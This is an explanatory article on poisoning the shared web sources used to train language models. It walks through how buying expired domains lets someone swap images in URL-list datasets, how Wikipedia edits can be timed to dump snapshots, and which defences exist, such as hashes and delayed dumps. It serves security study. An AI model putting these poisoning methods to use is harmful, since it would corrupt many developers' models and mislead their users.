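# Poisoning shared web sources: could one manipulation put the same flaw in many developers' language models?

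## How the same web text reaches many developers' models

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from trillions of words, most of them from the public web. The companies and institutes that build these models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and dozens of others) compete with one another, but they collect from the same websites, and many of them start from the same free archives. Anyone can publish on the web, so a person who wants to change what a model does can place text or images where developers will collect them as training data. This is called data poisoning.

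In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their training data but learn targeted mistakes from tiny amounts of deliberate error. They cite attacks that worked with 0.001% of a dataset. In 2023 they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they suspected that earlier research had skipped the practical question of how an attacker would get material into one. Poisoning is defined partly by motive, but propaganda aimed at human readers may have the same effect on a model if a collector happens to save it.

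Engineers would call the same flaw appearing in many developers' models a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent systems fail in the same way. They duplicate important parts on the assumption that two of them will seldom fail together. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, carried two identical guidance units, one as backup for the other. On its first flight, in June 1996, both units ran the same software, and both shut down within a fraction of a second of each other after trying to convert a number too large for the space reserved for it. The rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute into the flight.

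People also use language models as backups for each other. A user who doubts one chatbot may ask a second, and a company may have one developer's model check the work of another's. The models' agreement is evidence only to the extent that their mistakes have separate causes. If both learned a claim from the same planted page, the second model's agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true. The comparison with the rocket is imperfect, though, because developers filter the shared text and train on it in different ways, so planted text that affects one model may not affect another.

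### From a published page to a trained model

An online article, such as a local newspaper's report on a town's water supply, can influence a model only after a crawler has reached it. A crawler is a program that requests web addresses one after another and saves what comes back. Some developers run their own. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, runs one and gives the results away in periodic releases, which are also called crawls. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the August crawl ran from 7 to 20 August and saved 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites). About a third of the addresses were new to the archive. The October crawl has 2.16 billion pages by Common Crawl's count.

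Each crawl is a snapshot of a changing source, so if the newspaper corrects its article in September, the August copy keeps the error. The copy may also be incomplete. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, note that Common Crawl stores a page as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so it misses any content that appears only after a browser runs them.

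The next steps are easiest to follow at the Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers publish every stage of their work. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining corpus called Dolma 3, whose web portion began with 104 Common Crawl releases reaching to the end of 2024. Software first stripped out menus and page code and kept the readable text, which left 252.6 billion documents. Filters for spam, odd lengths, excessive symbols, repetition and non-English text cut the number to 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut it to 9.7 billion, a less drastic fall than it looks because many of the duplicates were the same page collected by successive crawls.

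Programs then sorted the surviving documents by topic and scored them for quality, and the scores decided whether a document went into training and how often. In one example plotted by Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest-scoring 40% of documents are left out and the top 5% appear seven times each. The finished mix contains 3.15 billion different web documents. This sequence, from extraction to scoring, is a filtering pipeline, and a planted text's inclusion probability is the chance that it gets through.

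If the water article survives, it becomes part of the corpus for pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in the corpus and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 went through as many as 5.9 trillion tokens this way. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. The Olmo team then adds a short intermediate stage, which it calls midtraining, on about 100 billion selected tokens, 22.4 billion of which again come from Common Crawl. Finally, post-training turns the model into a chatbot through fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for good results.

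This chatbot has no copy of the article to consult when somebody asks about the town's water. Any influence the article had is spread through the model's weights, along with that of billions of other documents. The model may reproduce a sentence almost word for word, paraphrase the claim, or show no sign of having been trained on the article.

### Retrieval, and why the route matters

The same article can also reach the same user through retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. When a question comes in, the system around the model looks up web pages and places their text next to the question, and the model writes its answer from both. An article published in the morning can appear in an answer by the afternoon. New text takes longer to reach users through training. For example, Olmo 3, published in late 2025, was trained on no web crawl later than December 2024.

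The remedies differ even more than the timing does. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online influence operations, notes that a developer can block a bad retrieval source by blacklisting its domain when the system composes answers. The site's operator may return under another address, and every developer has to do its own blocking, but the fix is easy and works immediately. Retrieved sources can also usually be traced, because assistants that search usually list the pages they used.

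Developers have no such list or switch for material already in the weights. A developer that suspects planted text has to work out which of several billion documents carried it, or may notice the behaviour without knowing the cause. DFRLab holds that "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". For the larger of the two Olmo 3 models, which has 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues report about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model on 1,024 graphics processors, at a cost they put at $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went into the base model, the part a developer would have to repeat. Leading commercial models cost far more. A developer that has released its weights for download also cannot recall the flawed copies.

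DFRLab's claim that retraining from scratch is the "only fix" is too strong. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between rival brands in small models during pretraining, and ordinary fine-tuning on clean examples then removed most of the effect in the larger of these models. They write only that repair "may require" retraining from scratch. A developer who knows exactly which false claim a model has absorbed can also train it to answer differently. Planted flaws are harder to fix when nobody has noticed them, especially if they appear only in response to a particular trigger phrase.

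A user sees a chatbot repeat the same falsehood whether it came from training data or from a web search. Asking again with search turned off distinguishes the two fairly well. The two routes are also connected, because a page that a chatbot retrieves today can also be collected for training in next month's crawl.

### Where developers' inputs coincide

Much open training data comes from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues report that it supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of the documents in DCLM and FineWeb, two other large open web corpora that model builders use. The 97% counts documents in the pool from which the Olmo team selected. Common Crawl's share of the text that the model actually processed is smaller, because web pages are short and the team favoured some sources over others. The shares below are calculated from counts that Ettinger and colleagues published.

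| Source in Dolma 3 | Share of documents in the pool | Share of tokens in the final mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 97.0% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Program code from GitHub | 1.7% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The mathematical pages are also a reprocessed part of Common Crawl, which brings Common Crawl's real share of the mix to nearly 79%. Wikipedia's share is tiny by comparison, but its text is very widely reused, and one edit there can reach everyone who takes the same snapshot.

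How long such copies stay in circulation surprised me less than it might a newcomer to the field, so the dates are worth giving.

The Wikipedia text in Dolma 3 dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model came out. The preprints stop at April 2023. The Olmo team took them from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. For part of the web portion, the team reused text that the makers of DCLM had already extracted. An error in any of these copies would pass to every developer who later used that copy, even if the live page had since been corrected. Developers also reuse each other's filtering methods, and the Olmo team's filters closely follow DCLM's.

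Two developers who use the same dataset do not always receive the same content. Carlini and colleagues distinguish datasets that a curator publishes as a finished copy, such as Common Crawl and Wikipedia, from datasets that are lists of web addresses, whose contents each user must download. Everyone who downloads the same poisoned copy gets the same text, while developers who use a list get whatever each address returns on the day they download it.

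Some developers also train their models on text generated by other developers' models. Olmo 3's midtraining data includes reasoning texts that Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ models generated, and mathematics pages that the Olmo team rewrote with Alibaba's Qwen3. What those models learned from their own training data could therefore have influenced Olmo 3, though nobody has shown that a planted flaw spread this way.

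### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their corpora. The fullest public accounts are the summaries of training content that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Providers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which the Commission describes as a common minimal baseline. *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that providers must list, among other things, the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped.

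OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, covers the company's current flagship model. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, but omits which crawls OpenAI used and what share of the training data they make up. OpenAI gives the size of the text corpus only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the highest option on the form. The English web text that the Olmo team kept from 104 crawls came to 8.14 trillion tokens, so Astra's corpus could include nearly all of that text or very little of it.

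OpenAI also names its own crawler, GPTBot, but describes the sites it visited only by category, such as research repositories, government resources and community sites. The company dates the crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest data, but the company does not say who.

Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names the company's crawler, ClaudeBot. A general Anthropic notice on model training lists openly available third-party datasets among the company's sources.

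The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades these summaries, found the same gaps across the industry. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL reports that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, now including those from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. By its preliminary count, 46 models still lack one. AIAL gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gives its best marks to small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. AIAL campaigns for fuller disclosure and uses its own grading method, but readers can confirm in OpenAI's summary that the crawl versions and domain names are missing.

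Several closed developers therefore share a source with the open corpora, though the extent is unknown. Graf and colleagues caution that the big laboratories' own crawlers may differ from Common Crawl in scope, frequency and filtering. DFRLab also stresses that text in the archive has not necessarily reached a model. Meta, for example, removes duplicates, filters and scores its data before training.

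### Four questions for any case

One manipulation can put the same flaw into many models only if several separate conditions all hold.

- What did the developers share: an archive, a snapshot, a list of addresses, a filter, a search result?
- Did the planted text get into a finished corpus, or into the pages a chatbot retrieved?
- Did it change what a model does?
- In how many developers' models did it do so?

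Anyone with enough storage can search an open corpus for the text. To show that the text changed a model, researchers must either train two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without, or test a released model. With a released model, it is hard to rule out that it learned the same claim from another page. To count how many developers' models the text changed, researchers must repeat the test on each developer's models. Outsiders can test closed models only through the finished chatbot, after post-training and sometimes with a search tool in use.

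## Expired domains in published image datasets

Most of the largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses, each paired with a caption that usually comes from the page where the picture appeared. LAION, a non-profit organisation, says in *Questions, answered* that it downloaded the pictures for its datasets, scored how well each one matched its caption, and then discarded them all. Publishing only the addresses saves a maintainer the cost of storing the pictures (several hundred terabytes for LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion pairs) and avoids some privacy and copyright problems. But it leaves whoever runs each website in control of the pictures.

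The holder of a domain name pays a regular fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can eventually buy the name. The buyer then receives every request for the old site's pictures and can send back any image. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one version of the data when compiling the list and later downloaders see another. The buyer cannot change the captions or add entries, but does not need to know who will download the dataset or when. Criminals already buy lapsed domains, including those of defunct banks, to exploit the trust that people and programs still place in them.

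### How much was for sale

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, seven of captioned images and three of celebrities' faces. They looked up every domain in the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of names, from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August, and counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups returned a record. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it for sale in August 2022. They left out names that a speculator already held, since buying those is slow and expensive.

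| Dataset | Release | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
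| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

(The paper's text gives a slightly higher range for the last column, 0.02% to 0.79%.) These percentages are small, but all of them exceed the 0.001% that was enough in some earlier attacks, and 0.01% of LAION-2B-en is about 230,000 images. A much smaller budget would also have been enough. At Google Domains' July 2023 prices, $60 a year or less bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, though Carlini and colleagues claim only that this is "often" so in the caption to their cost chart.

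An image dataset can contain expired domains on the day it is published, though older datasets generally contain more. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that roughly 750,000 of its images, or 0.1%, came from expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. The dataset's compilers had spent nearly a year gathering addresses, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

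### Who was still downloading

A swapped image harms only people who download the dataset after the swap. To measure how many people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests to them, starting in August 2022. They answered every request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

About 15 million requests came in each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading the datasets. The researchers therefore counted a download only when a single internet address met two conditions. It had to request at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on their domains, including some from each of the six, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for that dataset. Their plot of requests for Conceptual 12M supports this method because it shows visitors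 working through the pictures in the order of the published file. That order is random, so probably only someone downloading the dataset would follow it.

By this count, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times while the researchers held the domains, and a malicious buyer could have poisoned every copy. The paper gives the logging period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so the rate was about 70 or 130 downloads a month. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several machines. It is unknown how many of the downloads were by commercial developers rather than, say, students.

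Few people downloaded the billion-image lists whole. Most users tended to take smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which other compilers had drawn almost entirely from LAION-2B-en. Someone who buys an expired domain controls its image addresses both in the original list and in every selection that includes them.

### What altered images did to a model

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect in their laboratory on a copy of LAION-400M. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to give a picture and its caption similar numerical representations. It can then classify a new picture by finding the label whose representation is closest to the picture's.

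For each of ten ordinary labels, they found 1,000 entries that had the label in the caption and a picture hosted on a domain they could buy. They replaced all 1,000 pictures with one unrelated picture and kept the captions. For the label "apple", the training data then contained 1,000 copies of the same unrelated picture, each with a caption containing the word "apple". After training, the model gave the chosen picture the wrong label in 60% of cases.

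In the same training run, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, reject ten harmless pictures. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe with copies of it. The attack worked for more than 90% of the pictures according to the paper's main text, but for nine of the ten (90%) according to its appendix.

Each target required 1,000 altered entries out of 408 million, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and all twenty together required about 0.005%. Earlier work on this kind of model used datasets of about three million images and let the attacker write the captions as well. Ten pictures per attack is a small sample, and Carlini and colleagues trained only one model, so a second run might give a different score. Each planted error also concerned only one picture, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

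### The search for real attacks

For years, anyone could have carried out this attack, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had. They searched for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now returned different images.

For Conceptual Captions 3M, the researchers had the original pictures to compare. One domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern. A speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison turned up two more domains, but their owners had merely let the registrations lapse for a time and re-encoded the images.

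They also compared LAION-400M at its release in November 2021 with their own downloads from April and August 2022. By August, 183 million images had changed at least slightly, on 4.2 million of the list's 5.6 million domains. They inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence against a large, crude attack before August 2022, but much weaker evidence against a small one, because they inspected only about one in a thousand of the affected domains. It doesn't cover later years.

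People have also tried to spoil image data without using expired domains. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on the art site ArtStation in which users openly uploaded pictures bearing the words "NoAI" to taint future training data.

### A fingerprint for each image

Carlini and colleagues propose cryptographic hashes as a defence. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one pixel of a picture produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches a given string. The maintainer computes a hash for each picture while compiling the list and publishes it beside the picture's address. The downloader's software hashes each file it receives and discards the picture if the two strings differ.

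Of the ten datasets, only PubFig and FaceScrub already had such hashes, and almost none of the programs people used to download them checked the hashes. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also wrote an option for checking hashes in img2dataset, the program that LAION recommends and that produced about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

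A strict hash check discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the 2018 version of Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, most of which had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing or re-encoding. Perceptual hashes, which COYO-700M included, tolerate small changes. But an attacker can craft a harmful picture that matches a perceptual hash, so Carlini and colleagues do not regard these hashes as protection.

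Carlini and colleagues report that LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional "because many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". In img2dataset, the hash check is off by default, and the documentation describes it as an option for users who want to be "extra safe".

The conference reviewers who accepted the paper in 2024 complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no basic flaw in established security. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection, and that three more datasets had appeared without hashes since they first released their findings. Their argument is stronger, because developers' exposure depends on what they do when they download the data, and most of them leave the protection switched off.

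Hashes also protect a dataset only against changes made after they are computed. LAION (2024) dates its hashes for LAION-5B to March 2023, the year after the dataset came out. If LAION computed them from newly downloaded copies, any image that someone had swapped before then would have a valid hash.

### The lists since 2023

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. To clean it, LAION compared the hashes it had computed to stop poisoning with child-protection organisations' lists of hashes of known abuse images. This let it remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. The new version adds no addresses, and all of its links come from Common Crawl data up to September 2022, so their domains have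 had at least four years to lapse.

Some newer datasets have tried to avoid the problem. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion pairs also drawn from Common Crawl. The list includes a hash for each image, described as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection whose maintainers store the pictures themselves, so outsiders cannot change them. They can do this because they understand the pictures to be in the public domain, which most images on the web are not.

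CommonPool's links are breaking, as those in the older lists did. *LEMoN* (2024) reports that only 9.96 million images from a 12.8-million-image portion could be downloaded in November 2024. Its error-detection method also found mismatched image-caption pairs in the datasets it was tested on, some of them caused by images that had changed after indexing. The captions of vanished images stay in the list, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes, so anyone who acquires a dead address can pair a new picture with the old caption. Large hosts are unlikely to let their domains lapse, but *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) reports that the top 50 domains supply only about 45% of the samples in two English subsets of CommonPool, which leaves more than half on smaller sites.

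Researchers are still downloading from such lists in 2026. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes an attempt to fetch 940.9 million addresses from DataComp, recording whether each file arrived, opened and passed quality tests such as a minimum size. *Theia* (2026) describes how another team rebuilt 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a list of disaster images, using software that rejected partial downloads and error pages disguised as images. Such tests catch broken files, but a well-formed picture of the wrong thing would pass them, and only comparing it with the original or its hash is sure to reveal the mismatch.

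### What carries over to text

Most language models are trained on saved copies of web text, which someone who later buys a domain cannot alter. Split-view poisoning therefore does not work on crawls that Common Crawl has already published, or on corpora built from them, such as Dolma 3.

The risk remains whenever a developer downloads the content again. Carlini and colleagues list MMC4 and OBELISC, two collections that interleave web text with images, among the datasets without hashes. Their table also includes Falcon RefinedWeb, a corpus made for language models, and shows that at least 0.02% of its items are on domains that someone could buy for a total of $1,000. Buying those domains could affect a developer who collects material from the listed addresses, but not one who trains on RefinedWeb's published text. LAION advises against using its own datasets in commercial products but acknowledges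 that companies often train on open datasets of this kind.

The buyer of a lapsed domain can also publish new text there and wait for the next crawl. Hashes cannot protect against this, because web pages often change for legitimate reasons and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, there is no trusted original of the web to compare them with. A swapped picture does not affect anyone who downloaded the listed images before the purchase, but a planted page would reach everyone who uses that crawl. It would still have to pass their filters.

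## Wikipedia edits timed to the snapshot

Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but nobody can control it the way the buyer of a lapsed domain controls its pages while they keep paying for the domain. Volunteers watch for bad edits and undo, or revert, most of them quickly. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which vandalism lasted only a few minutes on average, so a developer who copied an article at a random moment would seldom get a vandalised version.

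Developers usually get Wikipedia's text from dumps, which are complete copies that anyone can download. Wikipedia forbids them to crawl the live site. Google told readers who wanted to reproduce its results with BERT, an influential early language model, to download the latest dump. A dump preserves each article as it stood at one moment. An attacker who knows that moment can edit an article just before it, and the edit stays in the dump even if a volunteer reverts it five minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning.

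*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) summarises research which found that editors limit the harm from many hoaxes by finding and dealing with them quickly. This works for human readers, because few of them see the page before the correction. But a developer who trains on a dump taken before the correction still gets the hoax, even two years later.

### Predicting when an article is copied

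Carlini and colleagues studied dumps of the English Wikipedia from 2022, when the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, made them on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying a block of articles in order of ID number, and the whole job took nearly a day. An edit to one article in the afternoon could therefore get into the dump while an edit to another article that morning missed it.

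An attacker would have to predict when, within that day, the software would reach a particular article. Wikimedia published each dump's progress live, so the starting time was public. The software also ran at nearly the same speed every time, so an article it copied six hours into one dump would come up about six hours into the next.

Wikimedia does not publish the time at which it copied each article, so Carlini and colleagues worked it out from the public record of edits. If a dump contains one edit to an article but lacks the next, the programs must have copied the article between the two. Those edits were often several days apart, but the programs went through the articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the range. The estimates were wrong by at most 27 minutes on average. Using one dump to predict the next added an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. They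 concluded that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour, on average.

### How long a bad edit lasts

Carlini and colleagues estimated how long malicious edits survive using the record of every Wikipedia edit from January 2021 to June 2022. Making malicious edits and timing their removal would have been the most accurate method, but they considered it unethical and made no edits. Instead, they identified reversions by the standard phrases editors use in their comments and measured the time between each reversion and the edit immediately before it. If the malicious edit was an older one, this method underestimates how long it survived.

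Half of the reversions came within about five minutes. Roughly 35% took more than half an hour, 32% more than an hour, and 10% more than a day. A minority of long-lived edits raised the average to 2.5 hours. An attacker who can time an edit to within an hour of the snapshot therefore seems to have about a one-in-three chance of getting it included.

### How one in three became 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues used a much stricter test for their main estimate. An edit fails if the software has already copied the article, or if a volunteer reverts the edit before the software makes its copy. Editing earlier reduces the risk of missing the copy but gives volunteers more time to revert the change.

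For each article the researchers had an earliest and a latest time at which the software could have copied it. They resolved every doubt against the attacker. An edit counted as too late unless it came before the earliest time, and they gave volunteers until the latest time to revert it. In simplified form, the calculation is:

*share poisoned = average over all articles of (1 if the edit came before the earliest copying time, otherwise 0) × (1 − chance of a reversion before the latest copying time)*

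They then shifted all the edits earlier or later by the same amount, tried many shifts, and kept the best result, which was 6.5%.

Carlini and colleagues present this figure as the share of English Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but it is easier to interpret as a success rate. If someone edited every article once, at the predicted time, at least 6.5% of the edits would end up in the dump, so a single edit would have about a one in fifteen chance of being included.

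The true figure is probably much higher than the 6.5% lower bound. By the researchers' reversion figures, an edit made a full day before the snapshot, with no precise timing, would still be in place about one time in ten. They also assumed that the attacker tries only once per article, and their data contain only edits that somebody reverted. A plausible falsehood that no editor notices has no reversion time, and it stays in every later dump until someone corrects it.

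Other factors lower the figure. Nobody could edit millions of articles in a day, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals. Carlini and colleagues chose the best shift with hindsight, though they think an attacker could find a good one from older dumps. The reversions they counted presumably include disputes between well-meaning editors, and volunteers probably remove crude vandalism faster than those edits. The researchers do not expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the whole encyclopedia. The attack is more worrying when aimed at a few chosen articles, because rate limits matter less there.

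The estimate also covers only whether edits would get into the dump. Carlini and colleagues did not train a model on an altered copy of Wikipedia, so they did not test whether such edits would change a model's answers.

### Smaller language editions

The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages in Wiki-40B, a Wikipedia dataset that developers often use to train multilingual models. The results ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one.

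The main reason is that dumps of small editions are more predictable. The software finishes a small edition sooner, so the timing can drift less. Small editions also change less between dumps, so the copying speed is steadier. Results for some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, were close to those for English.

A low figure doesn't necessarily mean that an edition is safe. Slovak and Slovenian scored very low partly because people edit those editions less often. With fewer edits to compare, the researchers could not determine the copying times precisely, and their method lowers the figure when the timing is uncertain.

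Multilingual models also tend to depend more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages. An altered article in a small language could therefore make up a larger share of a model's training data in that language.

### Two ways to protect the dump

Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day an article would be copied but not the hour, and would have to keep the bad edit in place all day to be sure it was copied. If the copying took 24 hours and a bad edit lasted 2.5 hours on average, the researchers estimate that the copy would miss 89.5% of such edits. The protection would be weaker if the attacker used several accounts to restore the edit each time someone removed it.

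Their more thorough proposal is for Wikimedia to hold each dump for a day before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. It would have to ignore changes by anyone else, or the attacker could use the same delay to remove good material. Volunteers revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so a day's delay would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in the dump as a five-minute delay.

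By a rough estimate, both defences would let through about 10% of malicious edits. The 6.5% estimated for a dump with no defence is lower because it is a minimum, which the researchers calculated by resolving every uncertainty against the attacker. The one-in-three chance from the simpler calculation is a fairer comparison.

Neither defence helps much with articles that few people watch. A delay also works only if an editor recognises the falsehood, so a series of small changes that each look reasonable could still get through.

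### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, mostly for other reasons.

Wikimedia decided in January 2026 to publish a new set of files and stop making mid-month dumps, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker. An attacker now has fewer dumps to target, but developers who want a recent copy are more likely to use the same one.

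The old system's programs copied the articles in sequence. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a new system that produces the files from a stored table of wiki content. An early version, outlined in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, filled its tables from a live stream of page changes and aimed to publish the files within two days. If the new export takes every article as it stood at one announced moment, an attacker could time an edit more easily, without working out the order of copying. A two-day gap would protect the dump only if Wikimedia used it to apply reversions. The task descriptions don't mention applying reversions or copying articles in random order.

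The old system is also still available. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* marks the old text dumps as deprecated and recommends the new files. But a Wikimedia developer told a user that there was no plan to remove the widely used file that contains the articles.

Wikimedia has also added SHA-256 hashes to the new files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*. The hashes show whether a file has changed since Wikimedia created it, but they can't detect a malicious edit that was already in the dump.

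Wikimedia's commercial arm, Wikimedia Enterprise, offers its own copies. Its *Snapshot API* describes free monthly copies, made on the 1st, and weekly or daily copies for paying customers. The copies can include a small number of articles that editors have already deleted, which disappear from the next copy. A free user could therefore train on a deleted hoax and would have to download the next month's copy to get a version without it.

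Each article in these copies comes with data to help judge how far to trust it, including the number of people watching the page, any restrictions on who may edit it, and the estimated probability that editors will revert the latest change. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use this probability to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next one. Each developer can therefore apply a version of the delay that Carlini and colleagues wanted Wikimedia to apply for everyone.

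The probability is a rough guide. In an example published by Wikimedia Enterprise, the model gave a 72% chance that someone would revert an edit to the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor had made 1,632 earlier edits and was trying to simplify one table cell. A developer who held back every high-scoring edit would probably hold back many harmless ones. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* states that the information is neither a filter nor a judgement of good and bad edits.

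Wikipedia's editors can also use the score to stop an edit before it is saved. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Provide AbuseFilter condition for revertrisk threshold* covers a change that lets automatic edit filters act on the score. The change excludes newly created pages, which the scoring model cannot handle. Blocking an edit this way keeps it out of every later copy of Wikipedia, however it was timed, but only if the model flags it as suspicious.

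Developers could also protect themselves without new tools by comparing each article in a dump with its version a month later and leaving out passages that editors had removed in between. The drawback is that the text would be slightly older.

### How much Wikipedia matters

Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT. It made up 1.5% of the Pile, a large open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released later, and 0.067% of the documents in the Dolma 3 pool.

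Carlini and colleagues argue that 6.5% is orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks needed. That comparison suits a model trained mostly on Wikipedia, but in Dolma 3's pool, 6.5% of the Wikipedia documents would be only about 0.004% of all documents. This is still four times the 0.001% that was enough in some earlier attacks, though the estimate assumes that the attacker edits every article. For some attacks, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share (see the section on hidden triggers).

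Wikipedia might influence models more than its size suggests if developers repeat it during training. Wikimedia Enterprise encourages them to do so, though it sells access to this data and so has an interest in the advice. EleutherAI did include Wikipedia several times over in the Pile, according to a *Washington Post* report that Wikimedia Enterprise cites. But Wikipedia makes up a tiny share of Olmo 3's final training mix, which doesn't suggest heavy repetition. Some corpora, such as DCLM and FineWeb, don't include a Wikipedia dump at all because they take all their documents from Common Crawl.

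Carlini and colleagues write that a malicious edit stays in a snapshot "forever". Wikimedia deletes old dumps after about six months, according to *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, an archive that researchers made for that reason. But copies last much longer elsewhere. Dolma 3, for example, includes Wikipedia text from March 2023.

A reverted edit normally appears in only one dump. Two developers would both collect it only if they chose the same month or took their Wikipedia text from the same older dataset. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI used a Wikipedia dump for GPT-6 Astra, let alone which one.

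## Comments posted on ordinary websites

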